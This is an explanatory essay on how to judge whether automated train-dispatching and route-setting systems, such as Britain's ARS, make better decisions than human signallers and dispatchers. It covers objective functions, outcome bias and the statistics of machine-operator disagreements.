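# Evaluating whether automated decision systems outperform human operators in safety-critical control

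## How railway traffic is controlled and what has been automated

Safety-critical control is the work of directing trains, aircraft or other machinery where a wrong decision can kill. Computers now make some of those decisions. An automated decision system chooses or proposes an action that a human operator (the person who controls or supervises the system) would otherwise have to choose. Their choices will sometimes differ. For example, the system may hold a train that an experienced operator would have let through. Finding out which decision was better takes care, because the same situation will not recur and accidents are too rare for simply counting them to give an answer.

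Railways are a useful first case because since about 1989 Britain has had computers that decide which train goes first when trains are late, and because railway equipment separates the safety of a decision from its quality more clearly than most equipment does. A signaller sets routes for trains, which authorises them to move. A dispatcher decides the order, timing and routing of trains once they deviate from the timetable. In Britain, signallers also do much of the dispatcher's work.

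### One train through a station

A fast train needs a long distance to stop, often longer than the driver can see. Railways therefore divide the line into block sections and, under normal rules, let only one train into a section at a time. Each section has a signal at its entrance. On busy lines the signal can show red (stop), yellow (expect the next signal to be red), double yellow (expect the next to be yellow) or green. Points, the movable rails at a junction, send the train one way or the other.

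Suppose a stopping train with the code 2J18 is approaching a station where it is due in platform 2. Equipment detects the train through track circuits, in which its wheels divert a small electric current in the rails, and its code appears on the signaller's screen. The signaller selects the signal where the route should begin and the place where it should end. This sends a request to the interlocking, the safety equipment that blocks any route conflicting with one already set, no matter who makes the request.

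If the request passes, motors move the points. The signal clears when track circuits show that the whole route and a safety margin beyond the next stop signal are empty, and detectors confirm that the points lie correctly. Balfe (2010) sets out these conditions in detail in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, a doctoral study written from inside Network Rail, the company that owns and runs Britain's tracks. Once train 2J18 has passed, modern equipment releases the route behind it for the next train.

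If another train is in platform 1, ready to leave across 2J18's path, the two trains will need the same piece of track at the same time. This is called a train conflict. The interlocking will accept whichever request arrives first and refuse the other until the track is free. Either order keeps the trains apart, but one may cause a minute of delay and the other ten, since a train held at the station can delay those behind it (knock-on delay). The interlocking doesn't take delay into account, so a person or an automated system has to choose the order.

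British railway staff use the term "regulation" for deciding which train goes first. Signallers consider the trains' speeds and stopping patterns, how late each train is, whether a platform is free and where one train could next overtake another. They can change the order only at junctions and crossovers, because trains cannot pass each other on plain track.

The interlocking's protection has limits. A failed track circuit makes the section look occupied, so the interlocking blocks all routes through it, and the signaller must then talk drivers past the fault at very low speed. People working on the track may also depend on the signaller to keep trains away. Designers can also make mistakes in the interlocking itself. Bickell's *Automation in railway control* describes how a signal at Milton Keynes briefly cleared in 2008 with a train visible in the section ahead. The cause was missing data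 in the computer interlocking, which the designer, design checker and tester had all failed to notice.

### From levers to screens

The first railways posted policemen along the line. They timed how long ago the last train had gone before waving on the next, but could not tell whether the earlier train had broken down out of sight. The lever frame, a nineteenth-century design still in use, replaced this guesswork. The signaller uses a row of levers physically connected to the signals and points outside. Metal bars attached to the levers form the interlocking. Pulling a lever moves a bar to block every other lever that would endanger the route. Signallers pass trains to one another using coded bell messages, and one signaller cannot clear the signal into a section until the next has turned an instrument to accept the train.

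Entry-exit panels arrived in the 1950s. The signaller presses buttons for the start and end of a route, and machinery moves everything in between. Electrical relays took over the logic previously built into the metal bars. Track circuits mattered at least as much. They detected trains the signaller couldn't see, so one person could control a far larger area. In the 1980s British Rail, then the state-owned national railway, moved the panel onto computer screens.

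These developments made the signaller's decisions easier to carry out and dangerous mistakes less likely. Automating the choice between trains required separate work. Dell's *Automatic Junction Working and Route Setting by Programme* described three methods for London's railways: equipment could repeat a fixed sequence, serve trains in order of arrival where lines merged, or follow a programme. According to Bickell, the programme machine that London Underground installed at Kennington in 1958 used electrical contacts to read a timetable punched as holes in a plastic roll. The machine was crude, but it worked. However, a queue or a fixed sequence sets the order of trains without any estimate of how much one late train will delay the others.

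British Rail's researchers planned to test automatic route setting before installing it. Hurley (1980), in *Train regulation strategies for automatic route setting in the Haywards heath area*, planned a realistic laboratory demonstration for part of the line between London and Brighton. If it succeeded, a prototype on the railway would follow. Annis (1981), in *Automatic route setting requirements specification*, also made installation depend on the outcome of trials. This work produced Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes from the timetable and decides priorities between late trains.

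ARS went into service around 1989 at London's Liverpool Street, the first of the new screen-based control centres. *A Supplier's View of Centralised Control as Used by British Rail* (Beadle, 1990) credits much of that centre's success to ARS's optimisation strategy, though this is a supplier's own assessment. By 2010 Balfe counted 11 signalling centres with ARS, and Network Rail planned to reduce some 800 signal boxes to 15. Rail Forum's *Better together… collaboration keeps the wheels turning… signalling success* (2023) reports that automated route setting was commissioned at Three Bridges, on the Brighton line, in December 2022. The project's backers expected better train performance, less work for signallers and fewer errors, each of which would need to be tested separately.

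### How ARS chooses

Balfe could not fully establish how ARS works from manuals, standards and Network Rail's engineers, and she had to check her account with the system's original designers.

Each day ARS downloads the timetable for its area. When a train enters the area, ARS reads its code, lists the stretches of route the train will need and compares the list with those of the other trains present. It marks a potential conflict where two trains will use the same track, in the same or opposite directions, or cross each other's path.

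Every ten seconds it then checks whether any train needs a route, aiming to keep two green signals ahead of each train where possible. For a train that does need one, ARS takes the potentially conflicting trains one at a time and calculates a weighted delay for each order. The calculation uses the class and priority of the trains, their present lateness and their forward movements as predicted from the timetable. Write D(i, j) for the weighted delay if train i goes first and train j waits. ARS will request a route for i only if

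D(i, j) < D(j, i) for every train j that potentially conflicts with i.

For example, if the weighted delay is 3 with 2J18 first and 5 with the departing train first, and no other train is involved, ARS requests 2J18's route. The interlocking must still accept the request. If the weighted delay is lower with the departing train first, or 2J18's route is not available, ARS makes no request and repeats the calculation ten seconds later.

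The procedure compares trains pair by pair, and Balfe describes no step that weighs one whole sequence of trains against another. Engineers set the weights separately for each location on each workstation, so a result from one installation may not carry over to another. Balfe interviewed a signaller at a centre where ARS followed the timetable without trying to resolve conflicts, because nobody had paid for the junctions to be programmed.

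ARS also works from less information than the signaller has. Its inputs include train positions and timetables but not the telephone calls in which drivers report faults.

### Working beside it

The signaller's screen shows a route once ARS has set it. It does not show which route ARS will set next, and a better display could not simply add this, because ARS makes no decision before the moment of acting on it. The signaller can query a particular train and may learn that it is waiting for another. One signaller told Balfe of a freight train that ARS reported as waiting, only for ARS to set its route 30 seconds later. That is less odd than it sounds. The reply reflects one pass of a calculation that may come out differently a few passes on. (Signallers' complaints about this are a large part of their distrust of ARS.)

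A signaller who wants a different outcome must therefore act before ARS requests a route. The simplest way is to set the route manually. The signaller can also remove a single train from ARS control, or switch ARS off for one of the workstation's sub-areas and route every train there manually.

Most of the signallers Balfe interviewed preferred another device, the reminder, which is a marker placed on a signal on the screen to prevent ARS from setting any route to or from that signal. Reminders are quick to apply, but one signaller in Balfe's material placed two and found that ARS had set the route in the meantime. Reminders exist to protect things like track workers and broken-down trains. If signallers also use them all day to hold back ARS, they may lose track of which ones are there for safety, and one interviewee was seriously worried about this.

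Some trains need the signaller's attention from the start because the database has no complete timetable for them. The signaller can route such a train by hand or give it a ready-made path across the area. In the second case, ARS gives the train priority over all other traffic, which is awkward because these trains are often freight and would not normally have priority.

Train movements in an ARS area depend on both ARS and the signaller, who decides whether to override it, so delay records from the area measure their combined performance.

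### Four functions

The word "automated" is too coarse for comparing such systems, because a system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

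Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, applied the model to three ways of running a screen-based workstation: manual control, auto-routes and ARS. Under manual control, the signaller sets every route. With auto-routes, the signaller sets up a path in advance, and the equipment sends every train that reaches the start along it. If a train is going elsewhere, the signaller has to cancel the auto-route and set another. The table follows their division of the tasks.

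| Function | Task | Manual control | Auto-routes | ARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Locate and identify the train | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing it | Recognise that a train needs attention | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing it | Check its route, timing and conflicts | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Choosing an action | Decide the route | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
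| Choosing an action | Check that the route is safe | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Choosing an action | Decide when to set it | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
| Carrying it out | Set the route | Signaller | Machine | Machine |

The interlocking does the safety check under manual control, auto-routes and automatic route setting (ARS). Moving from manual control to ARS shifts the choice between permissible routes from the signaller to the software. Auto-routes remove most of the button-pressing but don't decide which train gets priority, so an experiment comparing all three can help show how much of the benefit of ARS comes from those decisions.

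The ARS column makes the system look more complete than it is, because the table covers only the setting of routes. In a thesis, Balfe defined the job more widely and graded the same technology lower. Balfe counted telephone calls and paper timetables as part of acquiring information, and calls to drivers and station staff as part of carrying out a decision. On that scale, centres with ARS rank high for choosing an action but low for analysing information, since ARS deals with conflicts only as they occur. Balfe doubted that it was appropriate to automate the choice of action to that degree with so little analysis.

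### Advice and direct control

The four functions do not specify whether an operator must approve a decision before the system acts on it. An advisory system proposes a decision and waits for approval, while a direct system sends its decision to the track without waiting. ARS is direct because it sends requests to the interlocking without the signaller's approval. The signaller can only prevent those requests or deal with the result.

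Newer traffic management systems work further ahead and mix the two arrangements. They predict conflicts and help controllers re-plan the service. In the British installations that Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* describes, a simple route-setting function then runs the revised timetable automatically until the next version arrives. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists Switzerland's Rail Control System, which provides live monitoring and routing options, among the tools that support human operators.

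An advisory system can leave a record of what the machine proposed next to what the operator did, so an evaluator can compare the two. With ARS, a signaller who sets a route first usually leaves ARS with no decision to make, so the evaluator can't see what it would have done. There is also a practical case for introducing advice before automation. Bickell reports that specialists at Lloyd's Register Rail, an engineering consultancy, think a railway should begin with a system people can run manually, add decision support, and fully automate only where that support has proved highly reliable.

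### Where safety and quality come apart

According to Network Rail's technical specification (2020), the purpose of ARS is to meet operational requirements and reduce delay minutes. Network Rail can define the purpose this way because the interlocking keeps trains apart. For most purposes, an evaluator can therefore compare two orders of trains by delay and assume that neither would have caused a collision.

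The timing of routes can affect the safety of people whom the interlocking cannot stop, even when no trains come into conflict. In one such case, in 2013, a train killed a cyclist on a bridleway crossing near Witham, in Essex. The warning lights were correctly showing red, but they stayed red for long periods and some users had started judging for themselves when to cross. According to Bickell's summary of the official investigation, a "non-stopping" setting, applied to trains that were due to stop at Witham, had lengthened the closures, and signallers did not realise that it affected the crossing. The designer of the automatic route setting installation had also added a rule to delay the crossing's operation, unaware that the interlocking already provided such a delay.

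Air traffic control has no such layer. A controller keeps aircraft apart by giving pilots headings, heights and speeds. Computers can warn of a predicted conflict, but no equipment blocks an unsafe instruction before it reaches the pilot. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that human operators bear ultimate responsibility for operational safety. One instruction determines both how far apart two aircraft will pass and how much time each will lose, so a controller whose traffic runs later than the computer's plan may have made a poor decision or may have accepted the delay to keep the aircraft further apart.

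## What makes one control decision better than another

Bad luck can also make a sound decision look poor, because the delay record shows only the result. An evaluator therefore needs a standard for judging decisions that doesn't depend on how one afternoon turned out.

### Judging a decision without its outcome

Suppose a dispatcher can hold a local train for a late express or let it go ahead. Nine times in ten the express arrives as predicted. Holding the local train then costs 2 minutes of delay, while letting it go costs 6, because the express gets stuck behind it. One time in ten the express breaks down before the junction. Holding then costs 20 minutes, since nobody realises at first that the express isn't coming, and letting the local train go costs nothing. The average costs are:

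Hold: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 minutes

Let go: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4 minutes

If the aim is to keep average delay low, and the dispatcher can't tell which kind of day it is, holding is the better decision even on the tenth day, when it adds 20 minutes of delay that the other choice would have avoided. The quality of a decision depends on the outcomes that were likely given what the decision-maker knew at the time.

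People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students written medical cases that included every probability the doctor had. Matched cases differed only in whether the treatment worked. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 to 3. A physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the treatment worked, though in 46% of comparisons the student rated both cases the same.

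Twenty students is a small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists this replication as successful.

Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. A railway that reviews only decisions that had bad outcomes will find fault with some sound ones and miss poor ones that did no harm. Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging a play by whether it won the hand, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport managers.

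Outcomes are still evidence. If the evaluator doesn't know what the dispatcher knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect that there were warning signs. A single result provides very little evidence about which choice is better, but the evidence accumulates over many similar decisions. In the example above, the evaluator would need about 50 occasions of each choice before the 1.6-minute advantage of holding reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

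The standard is harder to apply when the machine and the person have different information. ARS does not receive drivers' telephone calls, so it may choose sensibly from its inputs and still choose worse than a signaller who has just heard about a fault. This would not be a flaw in its calculation, but it matters to a railway deciding who should set the routes.

### Dispatching as an optimisation problem

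To compare average costs, an evaluator needs to know what the alternatives were and what each would have cost. *Integer Programming Techniques for Train Dispatching in Mass Transit and Main Line*, by Lamorgese, Mannino and Piacentini, describes a mathematical model that provides both and underlies several systems in live use.

In its simplest version each train keeps its planned route, so the only thing left to decide is when it enters each section. These entry times are the variables, and a complete list of them, written t, is a schedule. Some constraints come from how fast trains can run. If a train needs at least 90 seconds to get through a section, then

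(entry to the next section) − (entry to this section) ≥ 90 seconds.

Others apply the rule of one train per section. If trains A and B both need the same junction, one must leave before the other enters:

B_in ≥ A_out or A_in ≥ B_out.

Each pair of trains adds one of these either/or constraints for every section they share. The objective function c(t) assigns the whole schedule a single number, usually a measure of lateness against the timetable. The task is to find the schedule with the lowest c(t) that satisfies every constraint.

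Standard solving software can't handle the word "or" directly. Modellers replace it with a variable y, which is 1 if A goes first and 0 if B does, and a very large number M:

B_in − A_out ≥ −M(1 − y)

A_in − B_out ≥ −My

When y is 1, the upper line makes B wait for A to leave. The lower line then has no effect, because it requires only that a difference be greater than an enormous negative number, which is always true. When y is 0, the lower line makes A wait for B to leave and the upper line has no effect. Fuller models include more choices. In *Constraint-Based In-Station Train Dispatching*, Schutt, Cardellini and colleagues let the program choose when each train enters a station, which path and platform it takes, and how long it stands there.

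The either/or choices make the problem hard. Five trains can pass a junction in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, ten trains in about 3.6 million, and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion. If the trains can change order again at the next junction, the numbers multiply. Many of these combinations are impossible in practice. Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues (2025) note in *DISPLIB*, a public library of dispatching problems, that even finding a workable schedule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows.

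Good programs don't try every order. Once a program has a complete schedule with 50 minutes of delay, it can discard any partial schedule that is certain to have more, along with the millions of ways of finishing it. It can also ignore conflicts until they come up. On one Italian line in January 2013, the early-morning problems that Lamorgese and colleagues solved contained 13,777 potential conflicts on average. Their program had to resolve 154 of them, which took about four seconds.

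Some methods also produce a lower bound, a total delay that no schedule can beat. If the bound is 50 minutes and a dispatcher's schedule has 52 minutes of delay, an evaluator knows that no other schedule could save more than two minutes, even if nobody ever finds the best one. Most published methods, however, are heuristics, which look for good schedules without proving how good they are. Many of the DISPLIB problems still had no known optimum after a six-month competition on them ended in April 2025.

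### What "optimal" leaves open

Kloster and colleagues define an optimal schedule as one that satisfies all the constraints at the lowest possible cost. Optimality in this sense is a strong guarantee, but it applies to the model and may not hold for the real system.

Samà, Meloni and colleagues (2015) acknowledge several simplifications in the model they present in *A multi-criteria decision support methodology for real-time train scheduling*. Trains keep to a fixed speed profile, so braking for a yellow signal and speeding up again adds no time. Station stops last exactly as long as planned. The model also ignores that an arriving train may have to form a later departure. Suppose it delays a train by six minutes at its terminus because few people are on board, but the same carriages are due out again almost at once. A dispatcher who gives that train priority will do worse on the model's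 c(t) but may have made the better decision.

Dispatchers and programs both work within a limited area and a limited period ahead, as *Solving the Real-Time Train Dispatching Problem by Column Generation* (2023) describes, and c(t) usually covers only what happens within those limits. A plan can therefore score well by sending late trains into the neighbouring area at a bad moment.

Inputs are never exact either. In *Robustness and delay reduction of advanced train dispatching solutions under disturbances* (2010), Corman, D'Ariano and colleagues computed schedules for the area around Utrecht Central and then ran them in a separate simulator with small random errors. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 seconds for arrival times in the area and 10 seconds for station stops. Delays were lowest when the simulator followed the optimised schedule but could change the order of trains when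 the errors made that necessary. It never adjusted more than one train per scenario. The optimised schedule performed well despite the errors in these light-delay scenarios, but Corman and colleagues warn that reducing delay generally conflicts with resisting errors.

### One junction, several verdicts

Even with a perfect model, we have to choose c(t), and that choice can determine which decision counts as better. Suppose local train B, with 60 passengers, and express A, with 400, are approaching the same junction. If B goes first, A loses 4 minutes and B loses none. If A goes first, B loses 7 minutes and A loses none. Sending B first therefore causes less total train delay, but sending A first causes less passenger delay, 420 passenger-minutes instead of 1,600.

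| Measure | B first | A first | Better order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total train delay | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | B first |
| Passenger-minutes of delay | 400 × 4 = 1,600 | 60 × 7 = 420 | A first |
| Trains within five minutes of schedule | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | B first |
| Trains within three minutes of schedule | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Neither |
| Longest delay | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | B first |

Counting passengers can give a different result when missed connections are included. Lamorgese and colleagues list lost connections among the things a cost function may include. If the 7-minute delay makes half of B's passengers miss an hourly connection, each of them arrives an hour late. Sending A first then causes 30 × 60 + 30 × 7 = 2,010 passenger-minutes of delay, so B should go first on this measure too. *Learning-based model predictive control for passenger-oriented train rescheduling with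 flexible train composition* (2025) also counts the people who can't board a full train and have to wait for the next one.

A claim that a system outperforms its operators therefore means little until someone names the measure.

The same thing happens with realistic traffic. In their Utrecht simulations, Corman and colleagues compared first come, first served with a program that tried to keep the largest knock-on delay as small as possible. On average the program's schedules had 137 seconds less total delay than the simple rule's, but 0.8 more late trains. In one conflict it sent a badly delayed fast train ahead of a slower one, which saved the fast train about three minutes and cost the other about one. By total delay the program was better, and by the number of late trains the simple rule was. (Only about two trains in 80 ran differently under the two methods, so both results rest on a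 handful of decisions.)

Small changes to the measure can also matter. Törnquist Krasemann (2015), in *Configuration of an optimization-based decision support for railway traffic management*, compared two objective functions for the Iron Ore line, a congested single-track railway in northern Sweden. One counted delays of more than three minutes at the trains' final stations, and the other also counted them at intermediate stops. Over 20 scenarios, the two objectives produced schedules with quite different structures.

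Both objectives were also flawed because they gave no credit for moving an early train along, and freight trains on the line often leave well ahead of schedule. As a result, the program sometimes left such a train standing when it could have gone on. A dispatcher could reasonably have rejected the program's schedules even though they were optimal by the formula.

### Where the weights come from

Samà and colleagues found no general agreement on which objective function to use for real-time train scheduling. The options they list include the largest delay, the sum of delays, the number of late trains and total travel time. Most railways care about several of these, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

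Comparing control decisions depends partly on how the penalty for a delay grows with its length. *An exact decomposition approach for the real-time Train Dispatching problem* uses a penalty function that Lamorgese and Mannino agreed with engineers from the manufacturer Bombardier and the Italian network operator. The function is made of straight lines that get steeper, so later minutes add more than earlier ones. For example, if each minute adds 1 up to three minutes, 2 from three to six and 3 after that, two trains that are each five minutes late have a combined penalty of 14, while a single train ten minutes late has a penalty of 21. This matches the view in *On the Benefits of Inoculation, an Example in Train Scheduling* that a few slightly late trains are preferable to one very late one.

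Kloster and colleagues also allow costs that rise in steps, for example by 1 each time the delay passes zero, three and six minutes. These steps resemble the way railways count punctuality. But a train seven minutes late and a train an hour late both cost 3, so minimising this cost does nothing to limit further delay once a train has passed the last step.

Cancellations need a separate penalty, because a cancelled train has no arrival time and so no delay. Without one, a system could reduce measured delay by cancelling late trains. *A model for calculating volumes of trains as flows given demand* (2021) sets a penalty of 1,000 for each cancellation and 20 for each period by which a departure is postponed. It also refers to a Swedish socio-economic framework with standard values for delays, longer journeys and cancellations, which at least gives the penalties a source outside the model.

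Priorities between trains are harder to specify. *Solving rescheduling problems in heterogeneous urban railway networks using hybrid quantum-classical approach* (2023) argues that the weights should reflect local dispatching practice, but railways often state their dispatching rules only in words, which leaves the particular values "somewhat arbitrary". The exact value matters little in the junction example. If a minute of delay to the express counts w times as much as a minute of delay to the local train, the weighted delay is 4w minutes when B goes first and 7 minutes when A goes first. A should therefore go first whenever w is above 1.75, so weights of 3 and 6 lead to the same decision.

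There is some evidence that this happens on a larger scale. In *Heuristic to propose few distinct solutions to the additional train scheduling problem*, Brugger, Pellegrini and Corman (2026) studied how to fit an extra train into the timetable on 14 Swiss corridors. They generated 2,000 instances per corridor with random weights on five objectives, and each corridor's solutions formed between one and nine clusters. The result may not carry over to live dispatching, but an evaluator can use the same method by varying the weights over the range that the railway considers reasonable and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the verdict depends on a policy choice.

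### Safety and worst cases

Safety can enter the calculation as a limit or as a price. As a limit, it rules out every plan whose risk is above some level r:

minimise c(t), subject to risk(t) ≤ r.

As a price, it adds to the cost at some rate λ:

minimise c(t) + λ × risk(t).

An evaluation can set a safety limit that no plan may break, however much delay it would save, or it can count collision risk as added minutes of delay. With the second method, a large enough saving in delay can justify extra risk. Suppose a collision counts as a million minutes of delay. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a collision then counts as one minute, so a plan that takes this chance to save two minutes rates better than one that doesn't.

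The either/or constraints in the dispatching model make avoiding collisions a fixed requirement, as the interlocking does on the real railway. Setting this requirement still involves a trade-off, because longer safety margins delay trains every day. But the people who write the rules make that trade-off in advance, and neither the dispatcher nor the program can change it to save a few minutes.

In air traffic control, the evaluator has to choose whether to treat safety only as a limit or to value distance beyond the required minimum. Suppose two controllers both exceed the required distance between a pair of aircraft, and one loses a minute by leaving more room. That minute was wasted if safety is only a limit, but it may have been justified if extra distance has value. Evaluators face the same choice when they assess railway route-setting near level crossings.

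The choice between average and worst results needs the same care. Holding the local train for the express had the lower average delay, 3.8 minutes against 5.4, but its worst delay was 20 minutes, while letting the train go never caused a delay of more than 6. A dispatcher with every platform full may be right to avoid any chance of a 20-minute blockage. An evaluator who scores that dispatcher on average delay is using a different goal from the dispatcher's.

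### Dominance

A decision dominates another if it is better on at least one measure and worse on none, so ranking the two does not require weighting the measures.

Neither order dominates at the junction, because sending B first causes less total delay and sending A first causes fewer passenger-minutes of delay. Suppose the dispatcher can move B to another track, so that A loses only 3 minutes and B still loses none. Compared with the original plan of sending B first, total delay falls from 4 minutes to 3 and passenger-minutes fall from 1,600 to 1,200. Both trains stay within five minutes, and no other measure in the table gets worse, so the new plan is better for anyone who cares only about these measures. Sending A first could still be preferable to the new plan, because it causes only 420 passenger-minutes of delay.

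Dominance is convincing when it occurs, but it leaves many pairs of decisions unranked, and every extra measure makes it rarer. It also depends on which measures are included. For example, if the new track takes B to a platform without a lift, the plan is no longer dominant once accessibility is included.

Samà and colleagues use a related method to help dispatchers choose a schedule. Their program finds the best schedule under each of several objective functions and scores every schedule on all the measures. It then uses data envelopment analysis, a benchmarking technique, to compare each schedule with the best performers and with mixtures of them. Schedules that fall short count as inefficient, and the program tries to improve them by adding constraints. The dispatcher receives the efficient schedules with their scores, decides which measures matter most, and makes the final choice.

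### Better than whom

A comparison also needs a comparator: the person, team or existing system against which the evaluator judges the automation. Suppose five arrangements handle the same set of late-running situations, with these (invented) results:

| Arrangement | Total delay |
| --- | --- |
| Average operator | 100 minutes |
| Automation alone | 92 minutes |
| Average operator with a screen that predicts conflicts | 88 minutes |
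| Average operator supervising the automation | 84 minutes |
| Best operator | 80 minutes |

The automation does better than the average operator by 8 minutes but worse than everyone else in the comparison. From the same results, a supplier could truthfully report that the automation outperforms operators, and a union that a better screen would do more good.

The average operator is the natural comparison for judging what automation would change on an ordinary shift. Lamorgese and colleagues report a rare direct comparison at a terminal station of the Milan underground, where an automatic system competed with the dispatchers. The system did 8% better on average both at keeping to the timetable and at keeping trains evenly spaced. Because it did better on both measures, it comes out ahead however they are weighted. The result also depends on the dispatchers at that station, who may have been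 better or worse than those elsewhere.

The best operator's results show what is achievable, although no railway can put that person on every shift. The best operator is also hard to identify, because results depend partly on luck. If 20 equally skilled dispatchers each work for a month, one will have the least delay by luck. An evaluator who picks that person and uses the same month's figures as the benchmark is comparing the automation with a lucky month. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the best operator on one set of situations and running the comparison on another.

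A new system often brings better information as well as automatic decisions. If operators get a display of predicted conflicts at the same time, some of the improvement may come from the display. The operators in the comparison should therefore have the best tools the railway could realistically give them without the automation. They should also work under the same rules as the program, since operating rules can forbid some of the schedules it would choose.

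Much of the research uses weaker comparators. Lamorgese and Mannino report impressive improvements over the control system then running on their Italian lines, which used simple heuristics. At Utrecht, Corman and colleagues used first come, first served, and they left a comparison with real dispatchers' decisions to future work. Beating a simple rule is worth knowing about, but dispatchers don't have to follow that rule and may already do better. (In automated driving, the law may supply yet another comparator.)

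In practice, a railway would often have an operator and the automation work together. The Norwegian and Italian systems that Lamorgese and colleagues describe are advisory, while the Latvian one controls freight trains directly and is advisory for passenger trains. Lamorgese and colleagues say that dispatchers follow the suggestions in almost all cases. If dispatchers followed every suggestion, the delays would be the same as with the automation alone. Any difference in delays must come from the few suggestions they reject, and depends on whether they were right to reject them.

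## What a disagreement between machine and operator shows

When a dispatcher rejects a machine's suggestion, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the machine was right, the dispatcher was right, or the choice made no difference. The first step is to find out why the two choices differed, because the reason determines what evidence could settle the question.

### Five causes

A machine and an operator may disagree because one of them searched further ahead. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) describes dispatchers as working from experience and simple rules, with very limited decision support. According to Lamorgese and colleagues, dispatchers have a few seconds to make decisions that may affect the network for hours. Suppose a program holds a freight train at a station although the single track ahead is empty. The dispatcher would have let the train go. But forty minutes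 later it would have entered a long stretch of single track just before a late express arrived at the other end, and the express would have had to wait. An evaluator can test this explanation by rerunning the program on only the next 20 minutes of traffic. If the program now lets the freight train go, the longer search caused the disagreement.

Signallers may look further than ARS, which deals with conflicts only as they arise. The signallers Balfe interviewed consider their whole area and sometimes the next signaller's too.

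The operator may also know something that is missing from the machine's data. In a recorded session that Balfe analysed, a signaller took train 5D11 out of ARS because it was stuck and ARS was keeping other trains waiting for it. In another, the timetable data routed a train through a section closed for engineering work. In such cases, the evaluator can add the missing fact to the program's inputs and run it again. If its decision now matches the signaller's, the missing fact explains the difference, provided that the signaller knew it at the time. Sometimes the machine has the better information. One signaller thought ARS had made a mistake when it sent a train in an unexpected direction, until he checked the timetable and found that the train's route had changed.

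A third possibility is that the machine and the operator have different objectives. After ARS was designed, Britain's railways adopted a punctuality measure that penalises trains arriving five minutes late or more. A signaller may therefore favour a train that is four minutes late over one that is already twenty minutes late, while ARS, which ignores the measure, may do the opposite. Another signaller complained that ARS runs trains up to red signals, which managers tell signallers to avoid in case a driver fails to stop. Balfe thought the local programming was probably keeping the track ahead free for a more important train. An evaluator can identify a conflict of objectives by scoring both choices on both measures. If each choice scores better on the measure it was meant to satisfy, more simulation won't show which choice is better overall.

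The machine's and the operator's choices may also be equally good. The Italian system that Lamorgese and colleagues describe ranks alternative plans by cost. If the first plan has a cost of 50 and the second 50.2, a dispatcher who picks the second has probably lost nothing. To check, the evaluator can rerun the recorded situation in a simulator many times with each decision, making small random changes to the trains' running times. If neither decision does better by a margin that matters to the railway, the case is a tie and should be counted separately.

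Finally, the machine or the operator may have made a mistake. On a single-track line, a dispatcher can send trains forward until each occupies track that another needs and none can move. This deadlock is bad under any objective, and the Italian system checks dispatchers' decisions for it because they make the final decision. Most errors are less obvious. A choice counts as an error if it was worse by the chooser's own objective, given the information and time available. To tell a slip from a mistaken rule, evaluators can show the operator the same situation some weeks later without saying who chose what. An operator who made a slip will usually choose differently the second time, whereas one with a mistaken rule will repeat the mistake.

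A disagreement can have several causes at once, and watching the operator doesn't separate them. Balfe coded signallers' activity every five seconds and concluded that even an observer with expert knowledge could not fully establish why the signallers intervened.

### How often the machine is right

If a choice has one right answer, simple algebra shows how often the machine and the operator should each be right when they disagree. Suppose two trains can pass a junction in either order and exactly one order is right. Let *a* be the share of all situations in which the machine chooses the right order, *h* the share in which the operator does, and *d* the share in which they disagree.

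When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so agreements contribute equally to a and h. The gap between a and h must come entirely from the disagreements. Let m be the share of all situations in which they disagree and the machine is right, and o the share in which they disagree and the operator is right. Then

m − o = a − h

m + o = d

Adding these and halving gives m = (d + a − h)/2. Dividing by d gives the share of disagreements in which the machine is right:

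m/d = 1/2 + (a − h)/(2d)

Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, the operator is right 90% of the time, and they disagree in 14% of situations. The share is then 0.5 + 0.05/0.28, or 68%. In 1,000 situations the counts are:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Machine wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

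In 1,000 cases, a machine that is right 95% of the time overall is right in only 95 of the 140 where it and the operator disagree, or 68%. The operator's accuracy falls further, from 90% overall to 32%. When they agree, they are right in 855 of 860 cases. A disagreement is therefore a good reason for a second look, whichever of them is better on average.

The formula also works backwards. If s is the machine's share of the disagreements, then

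a − h = d(2s − 1)

An evaluator can therefore measure which of the two is more accurate, and by how much, by judging only the cases where they differ. If one of them is right in 68% of disagreements over the long run, a sample of about 32 disagreements would typically put the result two standard errors from an even split. At a disagreement rate of 14%, the railway would need to record about 230 situations to collect that many.

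The result depends on each situation having only two options, exactly one of which is right. If there are three platforms to choose from for a train, the machine and the operator might choose different wrong ones. Suppose this happens once in 100 situations, with a, h and d unchanged. The machine is then right in 9 of the 14 disagreements, the operator in 4 and neither in 1, so the machine's share falls to 64%.

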